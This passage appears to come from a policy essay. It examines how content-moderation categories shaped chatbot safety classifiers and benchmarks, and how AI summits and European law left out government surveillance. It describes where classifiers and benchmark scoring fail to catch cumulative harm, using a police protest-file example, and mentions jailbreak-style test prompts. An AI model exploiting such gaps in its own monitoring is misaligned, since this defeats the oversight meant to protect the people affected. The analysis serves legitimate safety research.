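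Klonick compared content moderation to a legal system, with written rules and trained moderators who apply them. But the company writes the rules, employs the moderators and can replace either, and users cannot vote it out. Tarleton Gillespie argued in *Custodians of the Internet* (2018) that moderation is central to what platforms offer. A platform therefore has a commercial reason to remove posts that drive people away, but it has no similar reason to investigate itself.

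People in the field still divide those involved in much the same way. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026) reports on workshops with 43 experts on child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. It describes a contest between attackers, such as scammers and harassers, and defenders, such as moderators, child safety hotlines and law enforcement. Counting the police as defenders makes sense, because they arrest people who share images of child abuse.

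But platforms have sometimes treated governments as offenders. In 2018 Facebook banned the commander-in-chief of Myanmar's armed forces, and in 2019 it adopted a specific rule against deceptive campaigns run on behalf of governments.

A case much closer to the police file on protest organisers came to light in 2016, when the American Civil Liberties Union of California reported that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter had given user data to Geofeedia. The company marketed its software to police as a way to monitor protests. The platforms cut off or restricted its access, and in March 2017 Facebook told developers that they could not use its data to build surveillance tools.

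Facebook put that ban in its terms for developers, who received data in bulk, and not in the Community Standards, which moderators apply to one post at a time. The lists that AI companies later wrote for chatbots resemble the Community Standards.

### From posts to prompts

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to screen the inputs and outputs of its models. The paper mentions the moderation systems at YouTube and Reddit and aims to provide a blueprint for building such systems. It compares OpenAI's classifier with Perspective, a Google tool for finding toxic comments.

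Their categories were sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They wanted definitions concrete enough that different people would label the same text the same way. Facebook had faced the same problem of consistency with its reviewers. In a footnote, they suggested that misuse might mean any use that "the moderating body does not want to allow". Under this definition, engineers don't have to decide what is harmful in general, and the moderating body's own actions count as misuse only if they break its own rules.

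Markov and colleagues thought that such classifiers could eventually help make very capable AI systems reliable when the stakes are high. They thanked Miles Brundage, who had led the 2018 report on malicious use, for his feedback. By then, people working on moderation at OpenAI were already in contact with people working on AI safety.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta, acknowledged the influence of content moderation most directly. It called reusing online moderation tools "a reasonable starting point" for building chatbot guardrails, but argued that those tools fell short in several ways. For example, none of them treated a user's request and a chatbot's answer as separate problems, and each enforced a fixed policy.

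NVIDIA researchers Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) began their list in *AEGIS* with the categories that OpenAI, Perspective and Llama Guard had in common, because they considered these the most relevant risks and because the overlap made evaluation simpler. This method is sensible if the earlier lists were sound, but it cannot find a harm that all of them missed.

The fourth list belongs to a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark for MLCommons, an industry association that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI hardware. The table compares the four lists with Facebook's Community Standards as they stood in the early 2020s.

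| Category | Facebook | OpenAI, 2022 | Llama Guard, 2023 | AEGIS, 2024 | AILuminate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harassment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly, under crimes |
| Planning crimes; illegal drugs and guns | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private information | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright | Yes | No | No | Under "Other" | Yes |
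| Chemical and biological weapons | No separate rule | No | Under weapons | Under weapons | Yes |
| Medical, legal or financial advice | No | No | No | Under "Other" | Yes |
| Defamation | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Names a government:** deceptive campaigns | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| **Names a government:** high-risk decisions | No | No | No | Under "Other" | No |
| **Names the company that runs the service** | No | No | No | No | No |

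Most of the additions cover things a chatbot can do but a platform usually does not, such as giving medical advice or explaining how to make a nerve agent. Facebook's rule about governments did not carry over.

The other categories also apply to officials. MLCommons includes genocide among violent crimes, and governments have committed most genocides. But its definition of violent crimes covers unlawful violence, and three of its twelve categories have "crimes" in their names. Legislatures decide what counts as a crime, so a list built on crimes will usually miss harm that a government has made legal, as in the police example, where no law forbids the file.

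### From Facebook to OpenAI

Dave Willner, who had seen Facebook's one-page list and helped to replace it, brought his experience of platform moderation to OpenAI, where he was head of trust and safety from early 2022 until July 2023.

Others could follow him easily. Kelley and colleagues report that many trust and safety jobs, including policy design and threat analysis, resemble jobs in responsible AI. Experienced people were also available because of the cuts to trust and safety teams that Lazar and Nelson noted in 2023.

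But Willner's career alone doesn't show that he brought the list with him. He was not an author of OpenAI's 2022 paper, and its categories could have come from the large published literature on toxic comments.

People who moved from content moderation into AI also brought experience of governments as adversaries. Jen Weedon co-wrote a 2017 Facebook paper on information operations, which counted governments among those who manipulate political opinion. She later contributed to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a November 2024 meeting held by Mozilla and Columbia University in San Francisco. The proceedings found that the fields of trust and safety and of responsible AI still used different terms and risk frameworks, and that organisational and cultural silos kept them from sharing what they knew. So the AI companies had adopted moderation's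 categories without learning everything its practitioners knew.

### One request through a classifier

Llama Guard is a language model. To check a conversation, it reads a text with four parts: an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the format for the verdict. It then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the violated categories. The probability it gives to the first word serves as a score, so a company can choose how cautious to be.

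In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from the zoo. Llama Guard classifies the user's question and the chatbot's reply separately. It should label the question safe, because asking about buying a tiger is not a crime, and the reply unsafe, because it encourages theft.

Suppose a police analyst pastes in public posts about a march against pension reform and asks who is organising it and where people will meet, and the chatbot answers accurately. Llama Guard's six categories cover violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. Neither the request nor the answer fits any of them, so both should pass.

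A journalist planning to report on the march might send exactly the same request. If g stands for the list of categories and x for the conversation, the classifier calculates

P(unsafe | g, x)

The same x and g produce the same score for every customer, whether the answer goes into a newspaper or a police file.

Inan and colleagues designed Llama Guard to work with different lists, so a developer could add a category for political surveillance. But whoever runs the system chooses the list, and in this case that would be the police or a company selling to them.

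The training method makes the list even more important. Inan and colleagues took some harmful examples, edited the instructions to remove the categories those examples violated, and changed the correct verdict to "safe". A request for help with arson, for instance, is labeled safe if the list omits criminal planning. They did this so that the model would follow each customer's list, which is useful for a company with unusual needs. It also taught the model to classify a harm that is missing from the list as safe.

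Inan's team and NVIDIA's team both built their training data from prompts in conversations that Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness, in which paid workers tried to provoke harmful answers. Those workers had little reason to write the routine requests that a government department would make.

### Ten thousand harmless answers

MLCommons tests a chatbot with 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. The prompts represent "malicious or vulnerable users". Some of these users ask for harmful material outright, and others try a simple trick, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. Several language models together classify whether each answer breaks the rules, and people check a small sample.

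The score is the percentage of answers that break the rules:

S = (unsafe answers ÷ all answers) × 100%

A chatbot earns the top grade, "Excellent", if at most 0.1 percent of its answers are unsafe. Otherwise, MLCommons divides its percentage of unsafe answers by that of a reference system, which is based on two of the safest small models that anyone can download. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor". For example, if the reference system gave 240 unsafe answers out of 12,000 (2 percent) and a new chatbot gave 96 (0.8 percent), the ratio would be 0.4 and the chatbot would earn "Very Good".

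The police analyst might make forty requests a day, or 10,000 over 250 working days. If each answer names five people, the file gains up to 50,000 entries. The file would show who attends which meetings, who has stopped talking to whom, and who has become more important since the spring.

MLCommons allows answers that contain publicly available information about a person, so each of the 10,000 answers could be acceptable. If MLCommons graded the chatbot on that year of police work, the score would be zero and the grade "Excellent". The formula adds up the harm in separate answers, so it doesn't count harm that arises only when someone puts the answers together.

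Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the MLCommons benchmark does not cover long conversations or the cumulative effects of repeated use. Llama Guard does somewhat better because it can read a whole conversation, but that doesn't help if the analyst starts a new one every morning.

Platform moderators had already encountered the problem of patterns across many messages. Kelley and colleagues mention that companies look for scammers with classifiers that examine accounts as well as content. An AI company could examine its customers' accounts in the same way. The benchmark comes from the part of moderation that judges a single piece of text, which is also the easiest part to turn into a test.

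### What became of the entries about governments

Government surveillance was on a prominent list of language model risks before OpenAI published its categories. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper, described 21 risks. The malicious uses it listed included "Illegitimate surveillance and censorship", disinformation, fraud, and code for cyberattacks or weapons. The paper drew on AI ethics, AI safety, race and gender studies, linguistics and reports by civil society groups, a much wider range of sources than the moderation tools behind the later lists.

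The surveillance entry was easy to overlook even then. The abstract by Weidinger and colleagues listed disinformation, fraud and harmful code among malicious uses, but not surveillance. The next year, OpenAI's researchers cited the work as an example of a more rigorous taxonomy, so they evidently knew of the broader set of risks, but they chose a narrower list that left surveillance out.

This difference fits the inheritance thesis, because researchers who drew on many fields included surveillance and engineers who started from moderation did not. But it could also have arisen because surveillance is hard to measure. The DeepMind team was mapping risks, whereas OpenAI needed categories that a program could recognise in text. Whether surveillance is "illegitimate" depends on who is watching and under what authority, and a program may not be able to tell either from the text.

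AEGIS is a useful test of these explanations because it was a list for classifiers and did mention governments, including "High Risk Government Decision Making" under "Other". That phrase closely matches OpenAI's usage policies of March 2023, which prohibited high-risk government decision-making in areas such as law enforcement and asylum. If that was the source, the category came from a company's terms for its customers, the same kind of document in which Facebook had banned surveillance.

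The category for high-risk government decisions had little effect in AEGIS. It was one of nine subcategories under "Other", which together accounted for only 132 of about 26,000 labelled examples. The annotation guidelines defined hate, harassment and the other main categories at length but did not define this one. Annotators could label an example as a government risk, but NVIDIA's trained models could not, because their instructions left the category out.

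The following year, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis2.0*, kept the category for high-risk government decisions and tried a version of their instructions that named every category. Models given the full list were slightly better at telling safe from unsafe text than models given only the main categories. Their average F1, a score that combines how much harmful text a model catches with how often its warnings are right, was 0.803 instead of 0.787. This advantage disappeared once examples of chatbots refusing harmful requests were added to the training data. The longer list therefore did little or no harm to accuracy, but these results don't show that the models could recognise a high-risk government decision.

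AILuminate, published two months later, has no such category. Shaona Ghosh of NVIDIA is listed first on both AEGIS papers and on the AILuminate paper, so at least one person central to the project knew about the category. MLCommons wanted a simple list that companies everywhere could adopt as a minimum, and its working group chose the hazards by consensus. It is harder to agree on a category that names governments than on one that blames no one in particular. Contributors came from technology companies, universities and several public bodies, including NASA and the European Commission's AI Office, but there is no public evidence that any of them objected to a government category.

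The lists also differ on political opinion. In AEGIS, the harassment category protects people from being singled out for their "political activity, or affiliation". MLCommons tells annotators that an answer may demean people for their political affiliation without counting as hate. This exemption has a good reason, since people in a democracy must be free to insult a political party. But it removes one of the few rules that might have led a reviewer to notice that the people in the police file had politics in common.

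### The case for short lists

The best argument for these lists is that the harms they cover have many real victims. The US clearing house for child sexual abuse material received over 20 million reports in 2024, according to Kelley and colleagues, who also note that nearly half of people worldwide say they have experienced online hate or harassment. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager can do irreversible harm in one answer, and an engineer who can prevent that should not have to wait until someone has worked out a theory of state power.

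Many of the categories also have a basis in law. Almost every country prohibits child sexual abuse material, so a company can ban it everywhere without imposing one nation's politics on another. Countries have no comparable agreement on which kinds of police surveillance are acceptable. If MLCommons had waited for agreement, it might never have published a common standard.

A test also lets outsiders compare products. A school choosing a chatbot can check how often each one gives dangerous answers about self-harm, while a general warning that AI may concentrate power is little help in choosing.

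A crude rule against surveillance could also do harm. A classifier that blocked every summary of who was organising a protest would block journalists, historians and the organisers themselves as well as the police. The police might then buy a system without the rule, leaving journalists without a tool that the police still had.

The need for measurable categories explains much of what the benchmark leaves out. Ghosh and colleagues say it ignores "untestable" hazards such as environmental damage. It also left out bias, which researchers supported by MLCommons are now trying to measure. They began with gender stereotypes because they could write pairs of prompts that differ only in the gender of the person described, and compare the answers. As this explanation predicts, bias came closer to being included once someone had a way to test for it.

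But surveillance can be tested in part. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* showed that a tester can check whether a chatbot helps when someone openly asks for help with watching people. MLCommons could run a similar test without solving the problem of the 10,000 harmless answers, so difficulty of measurement will be a weaker excuse if later versions of the benchmark still leave surveillance out.

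### Safety outside the text

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of an AI model. Their example was phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may look just like ordinary marketing, and the danger lies in the page it links to. A model asked to write the email therefore cannot distinguish phishing from marketing. Training the model to refuse would inconvenience honest businesses, and criminals could still describe their request as marketing.

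Kapoor also took part in the Columbia meeting. François and colleagues reported growing recognition that safety is a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model inside it. They compared a general-purpose AI system to a hammer, which can hurt someone when used as a weapon or handled carelessly, and noted that a user's intentions are hard to know and may change.

Hazard lists are useful despite this criticism. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever receives them, so checking the text is a good safeguard. MLCommons describes its grades as measurements of particular hazards and warns that no evaluation can guarantee safety. It would be a mistake to treat a good grade as approval of everything a customer might do with the chatbot.

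The police file needs a different kind of check, in which someone knows that the customer is a police force, reviews its requests over months, and asks what officers do with the answers. An AI company could adapt the methods that platforms use to find scam accounts, but it would have to monitor a paying government customer and be willing to treat it as a possible abuser. The company would also need a rule to enforce. Facebook wrote one for its developers in 2017, after the Geofeedia reports, and AI companies have put theirs in usage policies and contracts.

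## Summits, laws and institutes: what governments put on the agenda

An AI company can prohibit surveillance in its contracts, but only a law or a treaty can bind a police force or an intelligence agency. When governments began negotiating over AI safety at international summits in 2023, they had to decide whether to put their own conduct on the agenda.

Britain hosted the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where codebreakers had worked during the Second World War.

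### Two risks at Bletchley

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, defined AI safety broadly as preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to individuals, groups, nations or the world. That definition covers the harm done by a police file that frightens people away from lawful protests.

Officials then limited the subject to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best at the time, plus a few dangerous specialised systems. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023), a UK government discussion paper for the summit, narrowed it further by leaving out powerful systems that do only one kind of task. This implicitly excluded facial recognition, a major tool of police surveillance.

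The UK government's second step was to concentrate on misuse and loss of control. Its example of misuse was a "bad actor" who uses AI for a biological or cyber attack, and it wrote of combating misuse "by non-state actors". That limit excludes misuse by any government, including North Korea's and Britain's. The government repeated it a week before the summit in a press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

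The press release also mentioned that the government's new papers on AI risk drew partly on UK intelligence assessments. Intelligence agencies assess threats to the state, so their assessments are unlikely to list the state itself as a source of risk.

The introduction named some wider risks, including misinformation, bias and mass automation. Officials said existing bodies could handle these better, and pointed to the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima process and national governments. It was reasonable to avoid duplicating that work, but the officials did not mention government surveillance, either as a risk they kept or as one they passed on.

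Military AI was also missing. Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that observers saw this as another attempt to avoid competing with existing talks. The Netherlands and South Korea had held a separate summit on military AI in The Hague that February, which 80 governments attended.

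In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank linked the limit to non-state actors to China's presence. In his account, talk of AI and cybersecurity in Washington was largely about China, and the hosts, who had worked hard to get China to attend, did not want an argument between the two rivals. If he is right, the British left out states to spare China, and every other government benefited as well.

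Seoul provides a partial test of this explanation, and shows that tact towards China cannot be the whole reason. China is not among the 27 countries listed in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), yet the ministers again wrote about "non-state actors", this time as groups that AI could help to acquire chemical or biological weapons, as Dawn's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at summit* reported.

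Arms control may partly explain why governments' AI agendas focus on non-state actors. In 2004 the UN Security Council required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors, and diplomats have used the term ever since. The focus makes sense for such weapons because treaties already forbid most states to build chemical or biological ones. No comparable treaty forbids a state to use AI to watch its critics, so focusing on non-state actors leaves out this risk.

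People at and around the summit also reasoned openly from earlier technology debates. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023), a commentary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, cited the cybersecurity industry's complaint that the internet was designed without security in mind, and expressed the hope that Bletchley would help to avoid a repeat. The term "frontier" came from the AI industry. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, four AI companies defined it in July 2023 when they launched a joint body, and in September the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that what the term referred to kept changing and that it left existing models out of regulation.

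### The guests and the people outside

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees for the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 120 entries: 27 visiting governments, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations, and seven international bodies.

The guests included several organisations from the community that formed around existential risk, such as Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, both known for criticising surveillance and biased systems, also attended, as did the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The hosts therefore invited at least some people who worried about state power.

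The list fits the stated rule for companies less well. UKTN (2023) reported that the organiser Matt Clifford said companies would be limited to those "building the most powerful models". But the hosts also invited two companies not known for building frontier models: Palantir, which sells data software to armies, intelligence agencies and police forces, and Helsing, a German defence company.

More than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter of protest. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the signatories' complaint that people were already living with "authoritarian biometric surveillance" and "discredited predictive policing". The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International, which are not on the guest list, and AI Now, which is. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, a British digital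 rights organisation, objected most directly, saying that UK government bodies were already using automated systems that exposed citizens to error and bias on a massive scale.

The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 took up the same point in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* on the day the summit opened. Britain's policing minister had been pressing police leaders to double their use of facial recognition on recorded images and to use live cameras more widely. Part of the government hosting the AI safety summit was therefore promoting the technology that the protesters feared.

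Practical obstacles also limited who attended. According to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), non-government guests learned of their invitations a month or less beforehand, while a UK visa took three weeks on average.

On the first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris made a version of the protesters' argument in a speech at the American embassy in London. She asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to be wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. In the second example, the police and courts of a democracy cause the harm.

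Of the eight roundtables on the summit's first day, the one on AI in society came closest to addressing the subject. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the group saw an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It recommended building on known solutions from trust and safety, thereby acknowledging content moderation as a source. It also wanted more research on governments' own systems.

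The other groups mostly treated governments as protectors. The misuse group discussed "bad actors" who might use AI for cyberattacks or to design weapons. The loss-of-control group considered restricting or even pausing some development, and thought this would depend on governments' ability to stop bad actors from evading the rules.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union said that human rights, privacy and data protection needed attention. They welcomed work on these issues in "existing fora" and reserved their own agenda for frontier risks. They did not mention surveillance or military use.

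### How the theme changed after Bletchley

Later hosts widened the agenda, and safety became one theme among several.

| Summit | Stated themes | Who endorsed the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | 28 countries, including China, and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries, without China, and the EU |
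| Paris, February 2025 | AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | About 60 countries, without the US and the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Seven pillars, including access to AI resources, science, skills, and secure and trusted AI | Over 90 countries and international organisations |
| Geneva, June 2027 (planned) | Human-centred, trustworthy and inclusive AI | Not yet held |

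A broader agenda did not necessarily bring government misuse into the discussion. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He did warn of surveillance, but by authoritarian regimes that he said had stolen AI to strengthen their armies and intelligence services. Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, partly because the text did not sufficiently address national security.

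Nolan (2026) notes in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the New Delhi meeting was the first in the series held in the Global South. Participants concentrated on sharing AI's benefits. They adopted voluntary principles and affirmed respect for national sovereignty, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. For a poorer country, sovereignty can mean protection from foreign companies and powers, but it can also give other countries a reason not to ask what a government does to its own citizens.

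### The International AI Safety Report, read from Africa

At Bletchley, governments also commissioned a scientific report from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. Some 30 countries and several international organisations nominated its expert panel. Bengio's team published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Both cover only general-purpose AI and sort risks under the same three headings.

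| Heading | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Fake content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, the global research divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

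Neither edition has a section on government surveillance or military use. The 2025 edition had a section on privacy, which could have covered state surveillance. Bengio's team dropped privacy as a separate topic in 2026, when they limited the report to emerging risks at the frontier of AI capability. They explained, reasonably, that other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel, were to cover a broader range of topics.

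However, "malicious use" can include use by governments. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) adopted the three headings of the 2025 edition, which they called the gold standard in the field, and applied them to Africa. Their first entry under malicious use was "Risks to democracy and human rights", and their first example was government use of facial recognition.

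They noted that many African leaders had no record of tolerating opposition. Activists in Zimbabwe feared that new cameras in Bulawayo would be used for political surveillance. In Uganda, the police said facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists pointed to the government's poor record on human rights.

Segun and colleagues also saw foreign states and companies as possible adversaries. They mentioned a 2020 report that accused China of watching the African Union's headquarters through Huawei cameras, which the Chinese government denied. They worried about dependence on American cloud companies as well. In the summits' official texts, such companies mostly appear as partners.

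People who had seen governments misuse cameras used the same headings but put that misuse first, which shows how much the choice of author matters. In other respects, Segun and colleagues used the field's usual terms. They listed terrorists who use AI for propaganda and called for an African AI safety institute, since the continent had none. Only 26.8 percent of the African states they considered had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

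Their examples are also weaker evidence about established democracies, because they mostly concern governments that already repress opponents. It is harder for an author in Kampala to name Uganda's police than for an author in London to do so, but neither has yet named London's police.

Better representation of countries would not be enough to get the topic onto a summit agenda. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda sent delegations to Bletchley, but those delegations represented their governments, which had no more reason than Britain's to raise it.

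### What the national security exemptions exclude

The Bletchley hosts had left wider risks to other forums, including two in Europe. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation of 46 countries, produced a convention on AI.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes three things:

1. It leaves untouched the member states' powers over national security, whoever carries out the work. A private contractor for an intelligence agency is therefore covered by the exclusion too.
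2. It exempts AI systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
3. It exempts systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes.

Because of the word "exclusively", the Act applies when a police force takes a system built for an intelligence agency and uses it for law enforcement. So it could apply to a police force that uses a language model to keep a file on protest organisers, but it would not apply if the country's domestic intelligence service kept the same file with the same model for national security.

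Member states asked for much of this exemption. In 2021 the European Commission proposed to exempt only systems for exclusively military purposes. National governments added defence and national security in their joint position of December 2022. Journalists at Investigate Europe, who obtained records of the negotiations, later reported that France had led the push.

Lawmakers gave their reasons in the Act's preamble. They cited the EU's founding treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the particular operational needs of security agencies. For military systems, they considered international law the more appropriate framework.

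The treaty required some exemption, but it does not clearly justify one as wide as governments chose. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The case concerned British intelligence agencies that obtained bulk data from phone companies. The judges held that EU privacy law for telecoms applies when a state makes companies hand over data, but leaves it to national law when the state collects the data itself. A company that sells an AI system to an agency arguably resembles the phone companies in that case.

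The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. It takes almost the opposite approach to the Bletchley agenda, because it focuses primarily on what public authorities do with AI. Countries have more freedom in how they deal with private companies. But Article 3 makes exceptions for national security, national defence, and research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use. The research exception does not apply if testing the systems could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

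A country "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. Those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

The convention excludes national defence altogether, in almost the same wording as the Council of Europe's 1949 statute. The drafters had no mandate to deal with defence, which is strong evidence that they left it out because it was outside their legal remit.

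It is less clear who insisted on the national security exception. Early in 2023, the drafting moved to a group open only to governments, reportedly at the request of the United States, so civil society groups could not watch the negotiations.

The AI Act and the convention leave intelligence agencies subject to national courts and to the European Court of Human Rights, which found in 2021 that parts of Britain's bulk interception regime had violated privacy and free expression. That judgment came eight years after Snowden's disclosures. A rule in an AI law would have applied before an agency started using a system, whereas a court usually hears about it afterwards, if anyone finds out.

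### A law against police cameras

Article 5 of the AI Act is the best evidence that democratic governments can treat their own agencies as a danger. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live facial recognition and similar biometric systems in public places, with three exceptions:

- to search for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
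- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder or rape, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even when an exception applies, police can use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. They have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if it is refused. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions, and it can choose to allow none of them.

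Article 5 forbids the police from using a live face-scanning camera to identify the organisers of a march against pension reform, because organising a lawful march is not a crime, let alone a serious one. If the police have good reason to think a wanted murderer will be in the crowd, a judge could allow the camera, which would then scan the face of everyone who walked past.

The rules are looser for recorded footage. Police may run it through facial recognition if they meet further conditions, including some link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. Article 5's rule on live cameras does not apply to the protest file, because the language model processes posts, not faces. The same article bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality, but the analyst isn't predicting crimes.

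In ARTICLE 19's *Joint letter to Keir Starmer re expansion of facial recognition technology* (2024), rights groups told Britain's new prime minister that the EU AI Act "broadly prohibits" live facial recognition. This slightly overstates the ban, which has exceptions. But the comparison with Britain was a good one, because Starmer had announced an expansion of police facial recognition on the day the Act came into force. The groups warned that this would make Britain an outlier among democracies.

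AI safety had little influence on Article 5 of the EU AI Act. In 2020 a coalition of European digital rights groups started Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric mass surveillance on grounds of privacy, discrimination and the freedom to protest. The Commission's 2021 proposal included a ban with exceptions, and the EU's data protection authorities soon called for a complete one. The European Parliament voted for a ban without exceptions in June 2023, but national governments negotiated exceptions back in that December. Researchers worried about catastrophic risk had more influence on the Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. An EU code of practice spells out those rules.

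This supports the explanation that the AI safety field left the subject to others, who in this case did the work. British campaigners have since adopted the word "safety" themselves. In Open Rights Group's *Artificial Intelligence*, a coalition called Safety Not Surveillance, whose meaning of "safety" included safety from the police, demanded a ban on predictive policing and biometric surveillance.

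### The institutes change their names

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test advanced models. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025.

In February the British institute became the AI Security Institute. It would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police.

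In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to evaluate American and foreign systems, and to look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. That autumn it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including a test of how often they repeated Chinese government narratives.

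Segun and colleagues treat AI security as narrower than AI safety. They define safety as preventing any unintended harm, including large social and economic effects, and security as protecting models, data and infrastructure from malicious interference and using AI for cyber-defence. By these definitions, both governments narrowed their institutes' work, although the American government did not put "security" in its institute's name.

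Neither institute had made surveillance by its own government a priority before 2025, so the gap existed before the new names. The new names did change who was treated as the adversary. Officials at Bletchley had avoided naming states, but by mid-2025 the American centre was openly looking for threats from hostile foreign states, though not from its own government.

### Inherited ideas or self-interest

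Frazier wrote in 2024 that officials in the United States, Britain and the EU had voiced concerns that originated with the AI safety community. The Bletchley agenda supports his claim. Its two risks correspond to the division between misuse and accidents that Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the prevailing approach in 2019, and some of the organisations that developed these ideas attended the summit.

But the exemptions in the two European agreements need a different explanation. The Council of Europe's convention exempts national security, even though human rights lawyers shaped it and AI safety researchers had little to do with it. Its exclusion of defence goes back to 1949, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. If governments left out their own security agencies mainly because of AI safety's threat model, we would not expect the same omission in this convention.

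Governments' conduct in other talks is more consistent with self-interest. Boulanin describes negotiations in 2023 over autonomous weapons, in which the chair proposed that such systems be predictable, explainable and traceable. The states that most resisted this language, notably the United States and Britain, had already adopted similar principles at home. They argued that humanitarian law contained no such requirements. That may be legally correct, but their position also left each of them to judge its own compliance.

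There is evidence on the other side. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that Harris announced draft rules for the US government's own use of AI at the time of the Bletchley summit. The final rules of March 2024 did not cover national security systems. In October 2024, the White House issued a separate framework that prohibited national security agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Officials had evidently thought about something very like the protest file, but they dealt with it in a policy that a later president could change without the approval of Congress or other countries.

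Each explanation covers a different part of the omission. Ideas from AI safety help to explain why ministers talked about bioweapons and rogue machines. No one had to persuade ministers to keep their own agencies out of international rules, and law and self-interest explain that decision better than ideas from AI safety do.

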